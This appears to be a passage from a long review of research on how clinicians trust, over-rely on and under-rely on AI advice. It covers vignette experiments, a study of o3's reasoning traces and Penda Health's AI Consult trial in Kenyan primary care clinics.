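Only the fear of unexpected actions applies mainly to agents, because an agent with the right permissions can act on bad advice that a chatbot could only give. An AI strategy consultant worried about "rogue strategies", in which a system does something outside its intended limits. The startup founder said that if AI wrote patient histories straight into permanent records without human review, it would eventually make terrible mistakes, simply because it would handle so many patients.

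Such fears are partly about the future. Nearly everyone Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed said that current systems need human oversight, and a fellow in AI ethics and policy would not call most of these systems agents. The professor of medicine considered the term "kind of a buzzword" for whatever current models could not yet do. Some people who say they distrust agents may therefore be thinking of an autonomous doctor rather than the tools available now.

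Labeling an alert as AI may also make clinicians wary. Eight of the 11 clinicians interviewed at Emory preferred a mock alert that did not mention AI, and a nurse thought that seeing "recommended by AI" everywhere could cause distrust. However, the alerts in each pair also differed in other ways, so the AI label may not explain the preference.

### Distrust among people who use AI every day

Many clinicians who express these doubts use AI regularly. Fifteen of the 17 German trainees used it daily or several times a week, mostly through free applications on their own devices. In the AMA survey, 72% of physicians named at least one way they used AI in their practice. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the figure as 81%, but the full report shows that this includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Wolters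 Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 9% of doctors never use AI at work, but the company sells software to clinicians and has an interest in reporting high use.

This is partly because physicians use AI mainly for tasks where they can tolerate or correct an error. In the AMA survey, 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Clinicians can also use AI without depending on it. Fourteen of the German trainees used it as a source of ideas, for example to check whether they had overlooked a possible diagnosis, and 14 said the decision remained theirs.

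How safe this is depends on how well they check the answers. Dreher and colleagues counted how many trainees mentioned each method:

| Way of checking | Trainees (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Compare with guidelines or standard references | 12 |
| Judge by their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Open the sources the AI gives | 6 |
| Question the AI further | 6 |
| Discard the answer if a contradiction remains | 4 |

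Comparing the answer with an independent reference is probably the most reliable of these checks. One trainee pointed out that noticing an error takes some knowledge, but trainees often turned to AI in unclear cases, when they were most likely to lack it. The AI's sources may not help either, since Ferber and colleagues' cancer agent gave faulty citations. Questioning the model again can produce the same mistake.

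Nine trainees used AI to confirm a judgment they had already made. Forming a hypothesis first is the safer habit, but the AI's agreement can also reassure a doctor who is wrong. One trainee warned that a leading question tends to get the answer the doctor wants. Another described a "false sense of security" when the AI gave the same answer. Seven thought general practitioners were especially easy to influence because they often work without a colleague nearby to consult.

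Stated distrust is therefore a poor guide to how a clinician will respond to advice. At Emory, 17 of the 22 clinicians who had used AI in practice were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations, yet 12 of the 22 named lack of trust as a barrier, so at least seven gave both answers. They may have been thinking of their colleagues' distrust, or trusted AI for some tasks and not others. In Germany, three trainees admitted that an AI's answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Others may have been influenced without noticing it or wanting to mention it in an interview.

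## Experiments on what raises or lowers clinicians' trust

Researchers can change one feature of an AI system or its advice and measure how clinicians' trust changes. This can reveal influences that clinicians may not notice or mention in interviews. Recent experiments suggest that trust depends heavily on features such as a familiar screen or a cited guideline, which can accompany wrong answers as well as right ones.

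### Trust as an inference from signals

In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 healthcare professionals in Spain rated 16 written scenarios about clinical AI. The scenarios varied three signals about outcomes (the system's stated accuracy, the timing of its intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five about process (familiarity of the interface, explainability, team consensus, supervision and personalization).

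The model behind the study, SPOT (Synergistic Process-Outcome Trust), treats trust as a Bayesian inference. Clinicians can't directly observe whether a system is reliable, so they start with a rough belief and update it with each signal. How much a signal should change that belief depends on how much more often they would expect it from a reliable system than from an unreliable one.

Suppose a physician thinks a new agent is as likely to be reliable as not, odds of 1 to 1. She then hears that her whole team supports it. If she believes a team is three times as likely to support a reliable agent as an unreliable one, the odds become 3 to 1, and her confidence rises from 50% to 75%. Next she reads in a brochure that the agent is 95% accurate. If she thinks vendors print such figures almost regardless of quality, say 1.1 times as often for a reliable agent as for an unreliable one, her confidence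 rises only to about 77%.

The Spanish ratings followed a similar pattern. Interface familiarity had an effect of 0.71, team consensus 0.64, explainability 0.63 and stated accuracy only 0.10. The five process signals made up 80.3% of the combined size of the effects, and the three outcome signals the other 19.7%.

Those percentages exaggerate the contrast a little, because the process signals would have made up 62.5% even if all eight had mattered equally. Per signal, process counted for about 2.4 times as much as outcome. The totals also imply that the other two outcome signals had larger effects, on average, than stated accuracy did. So participants seem to have discounted accuracy figures in particular, more than information about outcomes in general. (The size of such an effect also depends on the figures in the scenarios. A choice between 90% and 95% would probably move people less than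 one between 60% and 95%.)

Clinicians may discount accuracy figures because they expect someone else to have checked them. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed performance figures, whereas the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output and largely left it to institutions to judge whether the AI could be trusted. Patients may care more about performance. *Medical AI* (Wighton, 2026) describes a survey experiment with 3,000 US adults in which the AI's performance was the strongest factor in their trust.

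The order changes when researchers ask healthcare professionals directly what makes them trust AI. The 41 who answered a questionnaire by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez ranked clinical validation above explainability. This may not contradict the Spanish result, since a percentage in a scenario is much weaker evidence than a clinical trial. But people may also give accuracy more weight when they list their reasons than when they rate a system.

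Ríos-Díaz also found that participants' initial trust varied widely, and that demographics explained only about 6% of the variation. An earlier Spanish survey, *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, found greater acceptance among physicians and younger participants, and more trust among people familiar with the technology. These results can both be true, because a difference between group averages may be a poor guide to any one person's trust. A hospital could not reliably use age or profession to identify staff likely to trust an agent too much.

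Ratings of imagined systems may not predict behavior well. The participants had no recommendation to accept or reject and no chance to catch the system making a mistake. In a hospital, a clinician who finds an interface familiar has usually used it for months, so she also knows something about its errors. A scenario can provide the familiarity without that knowledge. The ratings therefore probably predict which systems clinicians would be willing to try better than they predict how clinicians would use them.

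Most of the signals also stay the same from patient to patient. The screen looks just as familiar when a recommendation is wrong, and even a true accuracy figure is the same for every answer. Such signals might help a hospital choose between two agents, but they can't help a physician decide which of an agent's answers to reject.

### Tool use that physicians can see

The reasoning trace does change from case to case. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, three US physicians compared traces from two versions of OpenAI's o3. One could search the literature, analyze images and use clinical calculators, and its trace showed these steps. The other had no tools and could only write out its reasoning.

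The 315 cases came from medical exams, textbooks and image quizzes, and each required an image. For each case, a physician judged which trace deserved more trust, or could reject both. The physician also ranked the final answers from the two versions and from GPT-4o, an older model that answered without showing reasoning. The physicians preferred the tool-using trace in 84.1% of cases overall, 79.1% of diagnosis cases and 89.6% of treatment cases.

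One of the treatment cases shows why such a trace can be persuasive. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma arrives at an emergency department after an hour of palpitations. Her pulse is regular at 194 beats per minute. Massaging the carotid artery in her neck, which can slow some fast heart rhythms, has not helped. The version without tools correctly identifies the rhythm and recommends adenosine, the standard first drug.

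The tool-using version also starts with adenosine. It then checks the plan against the patient's history and searches the guidelines for whether adenosine is safe for someone with asthma. The search returns a warning that the drug can dangerously narrow her airways. The agent changes its recommendation to verapamil, the reference answer, and cites the guideline. A physician can look up the guideline and confirm the one fact behind the change. However, the search helped only because the agent had first connected the asthma with the drug. If it had missed that connection, it could have cited an equally real guideline in support of adenosine.

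Physicians preferred the tool-using trace in 265 cases. Their main reason was that the agent had cited the literature or a guideline (119 cases), located the relevant part of the image (69), corrected itself (66), or used a calculator (11). Of the 50 traces they rejected, 21 went in circles or overanalyzed the case, 15 misapplied evidence the agent had found, and the other 14 misread an image or left a contradiction between two tools unresolved.

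The agent was right in 34.9% of cases (110 of 315), even though it could give up to five answers to each question. Even if the physicians preferred the agent's trace in all 110 of those cases, they must also have preferred it in at least 155 cases where the agent was wrong. The better of two traces can still end in a wrong answer, so these preferences weren't necessarily misjudgments. But they show that a physician can't take a convincing trace as a sign that the answer is probably right.

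The physicians' rankings of the final answers followed correctness much more closely:

| Tool-using agent's answer | Ranked first | Ranked second or third |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 105 | 5 |
| Wrong | 49 | 156 |

The over-reliance rate of 23.9% comes from the bottom row (49 of 205), and the aversion rate of about 4.6% comes from the top row. For the version without tools, over-reliance was 27.4% and aversion was 52.9%.

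These rates are hard to interpret because they come from a forced ranking. One answer had to come first even if all three were wrong, and the study counted that answer as trusted. If both versions of o3 were right, at least one still had to count as distrusted, which probably explains much of the 52.9%. None of the rates measures how often a physician would follow wrong advice, or reject right advice, when treating a patient.

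The two versions also differed in more than whether physicians could see tool use. The reported rates imply that the version without tools was right in only about 22% of cases, so physicians may have trusted its traces less partly because the reasoning was worse. To isolate the effect of visible tool use, researchers would have to show physicians the same answer with and without the tool record. The physicians did not know which version produced each trace, but a list of searches would have been a strong hint.

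The study had only three raters and apparently one judgment per case, so it can't show whether physicians agree with each other. One physician who strongly favored citations could have shifted a large share of the results. Exam cases are also tidier than real records. o3 is an old model, and its answers date from June 2025. The researchers chose it because newer models hide many of their tool calls, so physicians may no longer see the steps that persuaded these three.

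A citation is a fairly good cue only if the physician opens it, because the source may not support the claim. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), doctors based their trust on whether an explanation matched their own view of the case, while students tended to look at whether it reflected what the model had done. A doctor with the wrong diagnosis in mind would then be most inclined to trust an explanation that repeated it. Explanations also don't reliably help clinicians spot a bad model. In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) recounts an experiment in which showing clinicians the parts of an X-ray that a biased model had used did little to help them.

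### The same trust for AI and human advice

Researchers can also study trust by changing who the advice appears to come from. In a randomized study reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them.

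This is evidence against the simplest form of algorithm aversion, in which the AI label alone lowers trust. It doesn't rule out the form that Dietvorst and colleagues found, which arose after people had watched a model make mistakes. The clinicians at Emory who preferred alerts without an AI label might have followed labeled alerts just as often.

The result may not extend to people without medical training or to other kinds of advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source affected how credible participants found the advice, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in credibility and 1% in whether they thought someone should follow the advice. Internists can judge a recommendation by its medical content, so they have less reason to rely on its stated source.

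Physicians who treat the two sources equally may still rely on them inappropriately. If they ignore the source label, they will follow wrong advice from a machine just as often as from a colleague. The label should change their decision only if it gives them information about the risk of error that the advice itself does not. In ordinary practice, human specialists also differ from machines because a physician can phone them with a question and they share responsibility for the answer.

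### Perceived ability and benchmark scores

Physicians who judge AI advice by its content need to be able to tell a strong model from a weaker one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do I Trust the AI?* by comparing physicians' opinions of several LLMs with the models' scores on medical benchmarks.

The researchers first worked with physicians to write nine cases from different specialties. They then collected analyses of the cases from LLMs and from physicians at various levels of expertise. Each analysis covered the questions to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. A group of 11 physicians helped decide which qualities to grade, and another 37 scored each analysis on those qualities and ranked the analyses overall. The researchers then modeled how the scores related to the rankings to derive a Perceived Capability Score for each LLM.

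Physicians considered models more capable when they performed better on benchmarks, but an improvement among weaker models raised physicians' opinions more than an equal improvement among stronger ones.

There are at least two possible reasons. The last few points on a benchmark may come from obscure exam questions that matter little to ordinary clinical reasoning, in which case the physicians were right to ignore them. Or the stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but physicians can't tell from a handful of well-written analyses. If one model errs in 10% of cases and another in 5%, a physician who reads nine analyses from each would expect about one error from the first and perhaps none from the second, and even that one error might be hard to spot.

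We can't tell from the perceived score which reason is correct, because it summarizes opinions and doesn't independently measure whether the analyses were right. Nine cases are also a small sample for comparing models. But if the second reason is even partly true, physicians will be slow to notice when a hospital switches to a safer agent or when an update makes its current one worse.

### Lower trust, but the advice accepted anyway

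All these studies except the one on consultation advice measured trust mainly through ratings or rankings. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured both ratings and decisions. Its 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians, each went through 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. For each participant, ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. They then learned whether it had been right, and won or lost points.

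| AI recommendation | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 568 | 112 |
| Wrong | 374 | 374 |

The participants did sense a difference, since their trust in wrong recommendations was about 0.77 points lower than in right ones. Yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones. Overall, they responded appropriately 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had simply rejected everything. (The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the share of wrong advice accepted may have been slightly higher among people who answered.)

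The gap is more surprising because the two measures overlapped. Participants made their decision and gave their ratings on the same screen, and one of the three trust questions was how likely they were to act on the recommendation. A plausible explanation is that participants could only accept or reject the recommendation. In real life, a nurse with mild doubts might ask a colleague or repeat a test, but in the experiment those doubts may not have been enough for her to reject it.

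Trust also depended on things other than the recommendation itself. For each additional point of trust in one recommendation, trust in the next was about 0.27 points higher, even though the next patient had a different problem. Participants also trusted recommendations less when they found the case difficult. They could learn from feedback on earlier cases that the AI was often wrong, but not whether it was wrong in the current case.

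The participants were mostly nurses from a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked their credentials. In many settings nurses don't make the final diagnosis, and few hospitals would knowingly install an agent that was wrong more than half the time. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often physicians would accept an agent's errors. The finding that people can doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway is more likely to hold in other settings.

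The pilot also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 374 acceptances may have come from people who would have made the same mistake alone. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing the treatments clinicians chose with AI advice to those unaided clinicians chose. It also separates treatments the AI mentioned from neighboring options on a grid of possible treatments. Otherwise, a clinician who moves toward the AI's advice without fully following it, as some did in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, would look uninfluenced.

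Clinicians need a way to tell wrong advice from right advice if they are to reject more of the wrong without also rejecting more of the right. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. Participants made better decisions when they were shown how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when it was wrong but confident. Telling them its overall accuracy did not help. Wang draws lessons for physicians from this, although only a test with physicians at work could confirm them. The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better, so a questionnaire about their understanding would not have detected the improvement.

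## A trial of an AI second check in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult uses an LLM to check clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In a randomized trial with nearly 10,000 patients, clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that their patients did better. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts found that the advice was usually good, but that clinicians usually followed only part of it or none.

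Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, not a physician. Clinical officers study for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, said her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

### How the check works

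The officer types into the patient's electronic record as usual. Each time the officer finishes a field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's identity. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of each level of alert. It returns a color, a reason and a suggested action:

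- Green means no concern and appears as a checkmark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Acknowledging a red alert doesn't commit the officer to anything. The officer can close it and leave the decision as it was.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. The patient's blood test also showed low hemoglobin and very small red blood cells. AI Consult pointed out that the diagnosis left out the anemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia.

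Much of the design work went into timing, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to decide what deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs did, but early versions raised so many red alerts about gaps in the medical history that Penda relaxed the threshold.

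AI Consult has little autonomy. The record software triggers the model, which can't question the patient, search for a guideline or order a test. AI Consult probably would not count as an agent under the definition in Xu, Li and colleagues' survey. But most clinical agents also end by giving a clinician advice to accept or refuse, so Penda's experience is relevant to them too. OpenAI suggests that a later version could be an agent that changes the record once the clinician confirms.

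At Penda, the AI checks decisions that the clinician has already made, which is close to the habit that Sánchez recommends. Most of the systems described so far use the opposite order, with the AI proposing and the clinician checking.

### Why clinicians used or skipped the first version

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. They also spoke with 42 staff members, most of them clinical officers, to find out why people did or did not press the button.

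Officers' use of the tool depended heavily on how familiar the case was. Some used it for many tasks, but others used it only for complex or unclear cases, or occasionally to confirm a decision. One compared using it on a familiar case to typing one plus one into a calculator. Seven people recalled being skeptical or afraid at first, including afraid that the tool would replace them, and said that training and support from colleagues had helped.

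Staff also complained about advice that didn't fit Kenya. The tool sometimes recommended drugs unavailable there or tests that clinics like theirs rarely do, and it once mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. A slow network could delay the answer. Still, clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the responses they rated.

Obong'o and colleagues concluded that having to press a button for help encourages overconfidence, because clinicians who feel sure of themselves don't ask for help they may need. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, so she would have had little reason to press a button. But the current version runs automatically, and it showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

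Clinicians often did nothing with advice they had asked for. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the first version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits and contained invented or inaccurate information in 3.4%. In one such error, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In 62% of visits, clinicians made no change in response to the advice. In 362 visits, the clinician's notes contained a risk to the patient and the model gave helpful guidance, but the clinician went ahead anyway.

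The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits. In 67 of these, the final notes included some or all of the advice, although follow-up found no harm to the patients. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians acted on 58% of the potentially harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

Much of this apparent preference for bad advice could be simple reluctance to revise a plan. When the researchers re-examined the 37 responses with major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing could count as having followed harmful advice. But good advice about a risky plan required a change, so a clinician who changed nothing counted as having ignored it.

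### Coaching clinicians to act on alerts

Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025 and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran the same checks silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits across the two groups.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. At first this rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and tried to persuade clinicians to act on them.

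Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. It also asked them to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medication.

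| | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with AI Consult | 35–40% at the start | 20% after the rate fell |
| Visits left in red, without it | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The error figures come from physicians who rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Neither reduction in the first month was statistically significant.

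Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month Penda also removed some inappropriate alerts and fixed software that had been returning alerts too slowly. Coaching also did not help everyone, since the clinicians who left the most alerts in red got worse toward the end.

Clinicians might also have learned to write notes that passed the model's check without treating patients differently. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 graded the visits and 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could reflect notes adapted to suit an LLM. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason for a separate trial.

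Two patients' deaths show what can happen when a clinician does not see an alert or ignores it. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had AI Consult. The model raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen at that point, early in the first month, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool. The silent check, which the clinician could not see, had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

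### Treatment failure in the randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the automatic version improved patients' health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomized trials of generative AI to test this. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

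The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 of them in the main analysis. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. Neither the patients nor the assistants knew which officers had the tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure, without seeing the AI's output.

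Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These raw figures slightly favor working without the tool. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 means the odds of failure were lower with the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues don't spell out why, but the likely reason is that the two groups of officers saw their patients at different clinics. In this invented example, the tool lowers the failure rate at both clinics but appears to raise it overall:

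| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The AI group looks worse overall only because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. The real groups were also uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 8.6% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the AI group and 13% of the others. The statistical model accounts for differences between clinics and between individual officers, so its estimate compares the groups more fairly than the raw percentages do.

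In an analysis by clinic, the estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model used pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. With only about six officers per clinic, it is also hard to separate the effect of a clinic from that of the officers who worked there.

The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results are consistent with a smaller but useful benefit, no effect or slight harm. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That effect lies just outside the main interval and at the edge of the interval from the analysis by clinic.

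NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but only the adjusted odds fell. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to the hospital, and the reviewers did not link any of these events to the tool.

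Some features of the setting may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less to improve. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Many officers in the comparison group had probably also used the first, automatic version in 2024, and Korom and colleagues found signs that clinicians learned from it. During their earlier study, the share of visits in which the model's first check of at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among the others.

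### Better notes and similar prescriptions

The panel of family physicians also graded the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had higher odds of a better grade for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68). All three differences were statistically significant.

These are good results, but the records could have improved without the care improving. The software let officers copy parts of the model's advice into their notes, so some of the improvement may be the model's writing. Officers might also have examined patients thoroughly all along and started writing down more of what they did.

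The researchers found little sign of better treatment for the conditions they checked separately. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic treatment was correct for 42% with AI Consult and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure were also similar with and without it. These comparisons involved far fewer patients than the whole trial, so they could have missed modest gains. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult. That is more than the $0.04 the model cost, but the $0.04 doesn't include the cost of building and running the system.

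### How officers responded to 1,000 red alerts

To find out what officers did with the advice, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The physicians rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% as mostly so, or 91.8% in all. They then judged whether the officer had followed it. The detailed counts that Agweyu and colleagues report show how the two ratings combine:

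| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All alerts | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) | 1,000 |

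Officers were about as likely to fully follow bad advice as good advice. They fully followed 180 of the 918 alerts in the top two rows (20%) and 9 of the 42 in the two unsafe rows (21%). But they rejected bad advice outright more often, for 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts (40%) compared with 206 of the 918 good ones (22%). The percentages for unsafe alerts are rough because there were only 42.

The panel also judged whether each officer's decision to follow the advice, or not, was clinically justified. It was in only 28.4% of cases:

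| Officer's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |

In nearly all the unjustified decisions (701 of 716), therefore, the officer followed only part of the advice or none of it. Little of that advice was bad. Officers rejected good advice 206 times, and the panel found only 18 rejections of any kind justified, so at least 188 of the 206 were unjustified. By the same reasoning, at least 446 of the 532 decisions to follow good advice only partly were unjustified. In total, at least 634 of the 1,000 alerts contained good advice that the panel thought the officer should have followed more fully.

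This is clear evidence of under-reliance with real patients, at least by the panel's standard. Over-reliance was much rarer, partly because the model rarely gave unsafe advice. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice are better suited to measuring over-reliance.

The panel's standard may have been strict, though. In more than two-thirds of the decisions it judged unjustified, the officer had followed part of the advice. If an alert recommended three things and the officer did two, the officer may have dealt with the most urgent problem. Officers also know things the record may leave out, such as whether the patient can pay for another test. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. Advice can be safe and appropriate but still not worth acting on in a ten-minute visit.

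The reviewers also had the model's advice in front of them, which may have influenced them. In the earlier study, the physicians who rated visits had no information about AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared their ratings with the model's final color:

| Model's final color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
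| Green | 21% | 34% |

A red alert did signal a higher risk of error, but these physicians found no clinically important error in slightly more than half of the diagnoses left in red. Some of the officers who ignored an alert may therefore have been right. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain. As the bottom row shows, an officer who took a green checkmark as proof of a correct treatment would have been wrong about a third of the time.

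Distrust doesn't seem to explain most of the under-reliance. In the earlier study, all 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care, although 37% of those invited did not reply. In the vignette experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted advice they doubted. At Penda, clinicians praised the tool but often didn't follow its advice. Their complaints were mostly about particular alerts. One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others complained of recommendations that changed during a visit, requests for too much documentation or too many alerts.

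A more capable model might catch errors that GPT-4o marked green and raise fewer pointless alerts, but it could not by itself make officers act on advice that was already good. Coaching might help more. In the earlier study, the left-in-red rate fell by about half after Penda fixed the software and began coaching. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to increase use of the tool, because the researchers wanted to measure its effect in routine care. A larger trial with such coaching could test whether patients recover more often when clinicians follow more of the advice.

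## Trials of who should assess the patient first, doctor or AI

At Penda, the clinician decides before the AI comments. Experiments comparing this order with the reverse have found little difference in overall accuracy, but the order affects whose errors go uncorrected. Doctors who see the AI's advice first may rely on it too much, and an LLM that sees the doctor's answer first tends to repeat it.

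### A model that outscored its users

Interest in who should assess the patient first grew out of a trial from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

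Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without access to it. All 22 physicians whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so the physicians hadn't simply ignored it.

The physicians' two-point gain has a confidence interval from −4 to 8 points, which, as Sánchez points out, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The model's lead is also uncertain (2 to 30 points), because the model answered each of the six cases three times. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

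### Two assessments and a synthesis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how doctors and the model work together. They used the same six cases and scoring, but instructed GPT-4 to follow a structured collaboration. The model lists five diagnoses and seven next steps. It then writes a synthesis in the form of a table, which shows who proposed each diagnosis (the doctor, the AI or both) and summarizes the evidence for and against it. The doctor can discuss any of this with the model before giving a final answer.

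Suppose a physician's list for the 58-year-old man with chest pain is heart attack, pneumonia and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). The AI's list is heart attack, pneumonia and a lung clot. The synthesis would mark the first two as shared, pericarditis as the physician's idea and the clot as the AI's. Seeing that only the AI listed a clot would give the physician a reason to ask about the man's legs.

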